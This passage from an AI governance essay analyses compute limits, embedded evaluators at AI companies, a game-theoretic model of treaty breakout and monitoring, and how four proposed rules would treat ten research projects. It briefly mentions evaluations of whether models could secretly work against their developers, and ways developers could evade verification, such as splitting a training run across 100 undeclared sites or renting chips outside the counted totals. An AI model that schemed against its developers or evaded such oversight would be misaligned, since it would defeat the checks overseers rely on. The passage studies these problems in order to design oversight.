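A data centre with 10,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could do about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that computation, the remaining 1% would allow a training run of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. They would have to account for 99.7% to rule out a run above the limit. Researchers developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue with no more than roughly 10^21 FLOP each, which is 0.0003% of the data centre's yearly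 total and too small for any realistic bookkeeping to rule out.

Engineers could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly within the group but very slowly with the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that a running model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips have to share during training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The restriction would prevent large training runs but not small experiments, because each group would still have sixteen times as many chips as the machine in the NanoGPT contest.

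Most of the other methods in their 2024 report needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and check that the chip was doing its declared job. They estimated that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies now have to resident auditors. On 12 September, Amodei and Altman promised to admit them, and both described access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that for Anthropic, this meant evaluators could observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

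Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

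UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the choice of evaluators is good but the terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

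Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

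These evaluators assess whether models are dangerous and whether safeguards work, not how fast the company is improving its methods. One of them might see the 10% method in Anthropic's code within days, but would have no rule to judge it by and no power to stop it. If the method changed the model's architecture, Anthropic might also be able to keep the details out of METR's published report. Under a pacing rule, the same people could check compliance if they had a duty to report violations to a regulator.

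### Breakout time and the cost of monitoring

Even reliable monitoring helps little if it detects a violation too late. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more to give other governments time to respond. In AI, breakout time can shrink even while everyone obeys the agreement, because more chips make research faster.

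*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

In a simplified version with a constant speed of research, the catch-up time is T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying is about four times as fast, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

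Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. If both countries paused capabilities research but kept adding chips, each year of the pause would therefore double the speed at which the follower could do its own research. If it secretly resumed work after 12 months, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 8.6 months. After a 24-month pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The capability gap would be unchanged, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the violation and respond.

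Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0. If p is the chance of timely detection, a country can't expect to gain by cheating when 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5, so p must be at least 32%.

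Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a 32% chance requires m to be at least 0.383/w. When the leader has 12 months to respond, monitoring has to produce an average of 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months. When the leader has only six months, it has to produce them twice as often.

Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperating instead of racing raises a country's payoff by 1.5, so monitoring is worthwhile only up to 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the other side has at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by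 more than the agreement raises it.

Until then, Gan calls cooperation supportable, meaning that both countries would accept the agreement and neither would gain by cheating. The date changes with the assumptions:

| Version of the example | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
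| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, so both countries gain more from keeping the agreement. With monitoring at half the cost, month 31.8 is the end of the period the model covers, not the point where cooperation fails. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up.

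These dates come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan had no evidence for how much countries value survival and control, and used an example figure for the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

The results also depend on less obvious choices. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, the last month in which cooperation is supportable can fall from 18.9 to 12.4. When Gan replaces the chosen catastrophe risks with those from the model's own simulations, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

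The model also sets a low standard for monitoring, which only has to make cheating unprofitable. At the minimum level that does this, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68% of the time. Gan assumes there are no false alarms, but real inspectors would raise some.

In the example, only compute grows during the pause, so better methods would probably shorten the time for which cooperation is supportable. If secret experiments also made methods three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 12-fold a year instead of fourfold. That is fairly close to the 16-fold growth in Gan's case where compute doubles every three months, in which cooperation is supportable only until month 10.9. In the model, an agreement that froze the number and quality of chips would stop this time from running out, but in practice it would also have to control improvements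 in methods.

### Ending an agreement

Gan cites the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. That is much longer than the 36-month pause in Gan's example. To keep such an agreement stable, the two countries might need cheaper monitoring, faster responses, or a detection standard that becomes stricter each year. They could also schedule an earlier restart.

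Finke also proposes that an agreement last five years. If governments still couldn't agree by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend it by two years or end it. Finke models this two-stage approach on the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed countries to study ozone loss before they agreed on binding cuts. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

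None of the treaties Finke examined defines a goal that would end the treaty once met. Many set a duration, allow withdrawal, or both. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, was to run for 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension. A country could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea invoked one when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many members don't recognise that withdrawal.

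A condition for easing the slowdown may be easy to check but have little to do with safety. Everyone can tell when a fixed date arrives, but AI may still be dangerous then. Countries could also count AI incidents, but a few quiet years with restricted models would be weak evidence that stronger ones were safe. Finke thinks progress in safety research and society's preparedness would track the danger best, though such progress is harder to check. Finke expects governments to raise the compute limit in several steps, which would also release any overhang gradually.

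An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because other countries learn of it immediately. But Finke's four-month notice period is short compared with other international agreements, since about seven in ten of the 86 in one comparison required longer. If the follower in Gan's example gave four months' notice after two years of the pause, it could resume research in month 28 and would then need about five months to catch up, so the leader would have about nine months' warning in all. MIRI's stricter withdrawal terms would give the leader more time.

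### Powers, penalties and promises

The US government showed in 2026 that it could hold back finished models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. Nolan adds that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

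These powers can cost a company sales, but they apply too late to control the pace of research directly. Of the main American measures and proposals outside the companies' own pauses, the one from state legislators comes closest to a pacing rule:

| Measure | Binding? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on model releases, summer 2026 | Yes | Delay access to finished models |
| State legislators' proposed framework, 3 September | No | Would limit pace if companies agreed to it |
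| White House accord, 29 September | No | Adds oversight |
| US–China dialogue | No | Adds communication about risks and testing |

A binding pacing rule would need penalties for the research itself, and they would have to be large because small steps are so rarely detected. Suppose the 10% method saves a company $100 million on a $1 billion training run. If inspectors detected one in ten such violations, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion for the company to expect a loss from breaking the rule. Scher thinks penalties under a research ban could also include prison sentences.

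Governments are harder to punish than companies. Finke assumes a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. It would have a stronger reason to comply if countries could shut down each other's AI infrastructure, but that would require hardware they haven't yet built. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again, which hurts both.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on frontier companies to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for a new law. The five legislators had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. Companies would negotiate the framework with each other, and outsiders would be able to verify it. The legislators want companies to cooperate until progress on safety has clearly overtaken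 the race for capability.

The legislators' statement leaves the companies to choose the limits, the auditor and any penalties. The legislators don't see the framework as a substitute for government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

The companies have instead agreed to more oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the White House accord commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the same controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from the team and the auditor.

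The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

CNA (2026) reports that officials and company representatives set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will monitor alignment and prevent models from accessing other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines will make it easier to see whether companies keep their promises, but a company could meet all of them while doubling the compute it uses for capabilities research.

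Talks between the United States and China have so far focused on warnings and testing. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to create a system to alert each other to AI incidents. On 10 November, before their next meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

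The measures Bessent described don't limit training or let either country inspect the other's data centres. A direct channel could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation and would give the two governments some practice in sharing sensitive information. But each would learn only what the other chose to report, whereas deterrence in Gan's model depends on discovering what a rival wants to hide.

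## How the proposed rules would sort ten kinds of project

Inspectors who can see a project still need a rule for what to do about it. The table below applies four proposals to the same ten projects: MIRI's draft treaty, the AI Futures Project's compute shares, its nine-month age limit on models, and the capability or risk thresholds that Amodei, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project have each suggested. The verdicts are interpretations of the published proposals, and nobody who wrote the proposals has ruled on these cases.

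In the table, a frontier company runs all ten projects, because the compute shares and Amodei's thresholds would apply to few others. The age limit restricts only which models can help with research, so in its column the company's newest model, which is a month old, does much of the work. Without that model's help, the age limit would allow all ten projects.

"Allowed" means nobody outside the company has to approve or examine the project, although auditors may count its chips. "Monitored" means an outsider examines it, and "stopped" means the rule forbids it in this form.

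| Project | MIRI draft | Compute shares | Model-age limit | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pre-training run (10^26 FLOP) | Stopped | Allowed within the 5% | Stopped | Monitored, perhaps stopped |
| 10% cheaper training method, found on eight chips | Unclear | Allowed within the 5% | Stopped | Allowed |
| Further training of an open model (5 × 10^22 FLOP) | Monitored | Allowed within the 5% | Stopped | Allowed |
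| Training spread over 100 small sites (5 × 10^23 FLOP) | Stopped | Unclear | Stopped | Allowed |
| More efficient AI chip | Monitored or stopped | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Medical imaging model (10^21 FLOP) | Allowed | Allowed within the 5% | Unclear | Allowed |
| Interpretability tool | Allowed | Allowed within the 25%, if published | Unclear | Allowed |
| Agent that finds and repairs software flaws (newest model plus 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training) | Stopped | Allowed within the 5% | Stopped | Monitored |
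| Drone navigation model (10^21 FLOP) | Allowed | Allowed within the 5% | Unclear | Allowed |
| Military planning system (tools and prompts around a commercial model, no training) | Allowed | Allowed, and counts towards the 70% | Allowed | Allowed |

### Where the rules disagree or give no answer

The frontier training run is 100 times over the limit in MIRI's draft. Under the compute shares, a company with a million H100s could finish it in about three weeks. It is unclear how the thresholds would treat the run, partly because accounts of Amodei's proposal differ. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a power to block training if capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Under that version, the run could go ahead until an agency objected. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays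 next frontier model*, describes a law that would prevent training unless the company met the corresponding safety standards, so the run would have to wait until it did.

OpenAI's version also puts the burden on the developer, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But a regulator couldn't yet apply either Amodei's or OpenAI's thresholds, because neither proposal gives values for them.

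It is unclear how MIRI's draft would treat the 10% method. Article VIII restricts "dramatic" savings, but its notes cover all savings. The draft also counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches" as training runs. In these searches, engineers train many small models to find better training settings. If all the experiments behind the 10% method count as one search, eight H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, and the company would need approval to continue, but it might never need approval if each experiment counts separately. The draft doesn't define when a search becomes large-scale.

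A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP spread over 100 undeclared sites, with sixteen H100s at each, is illegal under the draft because the linked chips count as a single cluster of 1,600. Inspectors could approve the same run in a declared data centre.

It is unclear how the compute shares apply to this project because the AI Futures Project sets them as fractions of a company's compute without saying whether rented chips count. If they don't, a company with 50,000 research chips could double its research compute by renting another 50,000.

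MIRI's draft would require at least monitoring for any improvement in chip efficiency. A faster chip wouldn't loosen the draft's limit on undeclared clusters, because that limit is in H100-equivalents. A company could keep sixteen H100s at an undeclared site, but only three chips that each did the work of five H100s. The draft restricts work on more efficient chips mainly because such chips are easier to hide. The other rules would let the company design the chip and then use it to get more research out of the same 5%. The age limit might prevent the company from using its newest model to help with the design, but the AI Futures Project doesn't say whether chip design counts as AI R&D.

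The medical model and the drone model get the same verdict under every rule, even though the drone might carry a weapon. The compute shares allow the medical model, but it would have to compete with the company's next frontier model for the 5%. MIRI's draft, the strictest of the four on general models, restricts medical research less. The AI Futures Project lists "beneficial compute" among the other quantities a rule could target. Reserving a share for beneficial work would remove the competition with frontier models, but someone would have to decide which work is beneficial.

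The interpretability tool passes three of the rules, though anyone who used the tool's findings to improve training would need a new ruling under MIRI's draft. Its status under the age limit is unclear because the AI Futures Project would exempt safety research only if the exemption proved workable.

MIRI's draft treaty would block the software-repair agent because its training exceeds the 10^23 FLOP limit for existing models. The treaty's Technical Body could make an exception for work it considers safe, but the United States or China could veto the exception. Either might do so because the agent could also help an attacker.

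The age limit would let the company build the agent with older assistants. The finished agent could repair the billing system immediately but would have to wait nine months to repair the training code. Auditors couldn't realistically classify every repair, since UA.News reports that Anthropic alone has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. It would be easier to deny the agent access to the training code and have auditors check its permissions.

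The military planning system is the only one of the ten projects that every rule clearly allows, because nobody trains a model for it. A capability threshold would catch gains from better tools only if testers re-examined the system after each major change to its tools.

### Six distinctions, and who could judge them

Most of the disagreements in the table come from six differences between projects. Each needs its own judge and its own evidence:

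| Distinction | Example | Who could judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General or application-specific capability | Frontier model or X-ray reader | Government testing agency | Scores on general tests before and after training |
| Scale of compute | 10^26 FLOP or eight chips | Data-centre inspectors | Chip counts and records of computing jobs |
| Effect on the cost of later training | 10% method or a new chatbot feature | Independent laboratory | Models trained with and without the method |
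| Effect on the ability to verify | 100 linked sites or one declared data centre | Inspectors who search for hidden projects | Trials in which a team tries to hide a training run |
| Who may use the result | Repair agent for selected defenders or for anyone | Auditors who can read contracts | Contracts, licences and access permissions |
| Whether AI systems do the research | Method found by a person or by the newest model | Evaluators inside the company | Logs of which model wrote and ran which code |

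A project's label doesn't reliably show whether its model has general abilities. An X-ray reader trained only on X-rays can't draft a contract, but one built on an open language model probably can. The testing agency should compare the finished model with the one engineers started from. If the finished model doesn't score higher on general tests, the medical training added little general ability. The agency would have to test any new training method separately.

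It is even harder to judge whether a project will lead to superintelligence. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That phrase describes a result, so it doesn't by itself determine which of the ten projects should stop today. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the problem by presuming that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove only the breach. The drawback is that the same presumption would apply to a developer whose oversized model is harmless.

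Compute is the easiest of the six to judge, but the rule has to define how to count it. Chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, so a developer might try to reduce its total through its choice of number format. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

To measure a method's effect on later training costs, an independent laboratory would have to test it on large models as well as small ones. But a large test might exceed the training limit. The regulator would have to either exempt the laboratory and require strict security for the resulting models, or rely on small tests that could miss an advance as important as the transformer.

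The rules should test separately for effects on verification, because a project can weaken inspections without making any model more capable. This matters much more between rival governments than inside one country, where an auditor with access to a company's accounts could see payments for outside computing. The AI Futures Project calls chips that an international agreement doesn't monitor "dark compute", and wants governments to act early to limit it.

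Restrictions on who may use a result do little to slow the company that produced it, but they affect how fast the result spreads. If the company keeps the 10% method secret, outsiders may not learn that training has become cheaper until they test its next model.

For AI-run research, the age limit needs a rule for when a model's age starts. Suppose engineers train a two-year-old model for another month. If its age restarts, even a small correction would bar it from research for nine months. Otherwise, the company could turn an old model into a much stronger researcher and use it immediately. The AI Futures Project also considers a more complicated version that would bar models above a certain capability score from AI R&D. That would avoid the age problem, but auditors would need test scores that the company couldn't manipulate.

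### Twelve methods in a year

Suppose the company's engineers find one method each month that cuts training compute by 10%, using eight chips each time. A regulator who looks at each method separately sees a minor saving and lets it pass. If the gains don't overlap, after twelve months training needs 28% as much compute (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28), so it is about 3.5 times as efficient. If they overlap as much as the gains in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, measured on a logarithmic scale, training is about 2.3 times as efficient.

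Cumulative accounting would catch the series. The regulator could require a review whenever the combined saving since the last review passed 25%. Two methods save 19% and three save 27%, so the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth methods would each trigger a review. Four reviews a year are manageable, but the team that found the third method might reasonably complain, because it did nothing that the first two teams hadn't done. Teams would also have a reason to understate their savings, so the regulator should measure the methods together instead of adding up the company's own estimates. Measuring them together would also account for overlap between methods.

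A separate total for each company isn't enough if companies publish their methods. If twelve companies each found and published one method, none would have contributed more than 10%, yet all of them could train 3.5 times as efficiently. The regulator could measure progress across the whole field by training a reference model each year with the best known methods and recording how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score. Article XIII of MIRI's draft similarly lets the Technical Body test models from declared training runs to decide whether the limits need to change. Such tests would miss methods that companies kept secret, so embedded evaluators would have to report those confidentially.

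### Projects, organisations or yearly totals

Judging projects one by one lets a regulator stop dangerous work and leave the rest alone, but it works only if there are few projects to judge. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the Executive Council changes the number. That might be enough for suspected secret data centres, but it is far too few for thousands of eight-chip experiments. Engineers also couldn't tell a regulator accurately how much a method saves until they had already developed the method.

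There are far fewer organisations to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on the contributor lists for six large models. They estimate that perhaps only hundreds of these staff are critical to frontier development. Embedded evaluators could get to know the main teams. TheZvi asks who would audit companies' risk reports and decide whether they are good enough, and sees embedded evaluators as a possible partial answer.

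But if the same engineers left to start a small firm, most of the verdicts under the compute shares and Amodei's thresholds would change to "allowed", because those rules are meant for frontier companies. The firm could license its methods to the engineers' former employer, since the AI Futures Project's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data doesn't mention methods. A rule for organisations should count research that a company pays for elsewhere as the company's own.

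A limit on totals needs the fewest judgements. The compute shares already work this way, and MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. But such a limit counts an hour of computing for cancer detection the same as an hour for a frontier model. A yearly limit on algorithmic progress would also need a fixed starting date, because if it allowed a threefold gain and started again each January, methods could still become 27 times as efficient in three years.

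The three approaches work best together. The main limit should be on totals, and each organisation should be responsible for reporting its share. The regulator would then review individual projects only if they involved large training runs, training across many sites, or new chips. There are relatively few of these projects, and most leave physical evidence. Nobody would have to rule on the 10% method, because its effect would show up in the yearly reference test and the regulator would lower the limit on training runs to compensate.

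If methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP, lowered to match, would fall to about 2.9 × 10^23 after one year. After five and a half years it would reach 10^21 FLOP, the size of the medical imaging model. At 2.3 times a year, that would take a little over eight years. The regulator would then have to exempt application-specific models or forbid work that MIRI's draft encourages. Even a rule based on total compute would therefore eventually require someone to decide which models are general.
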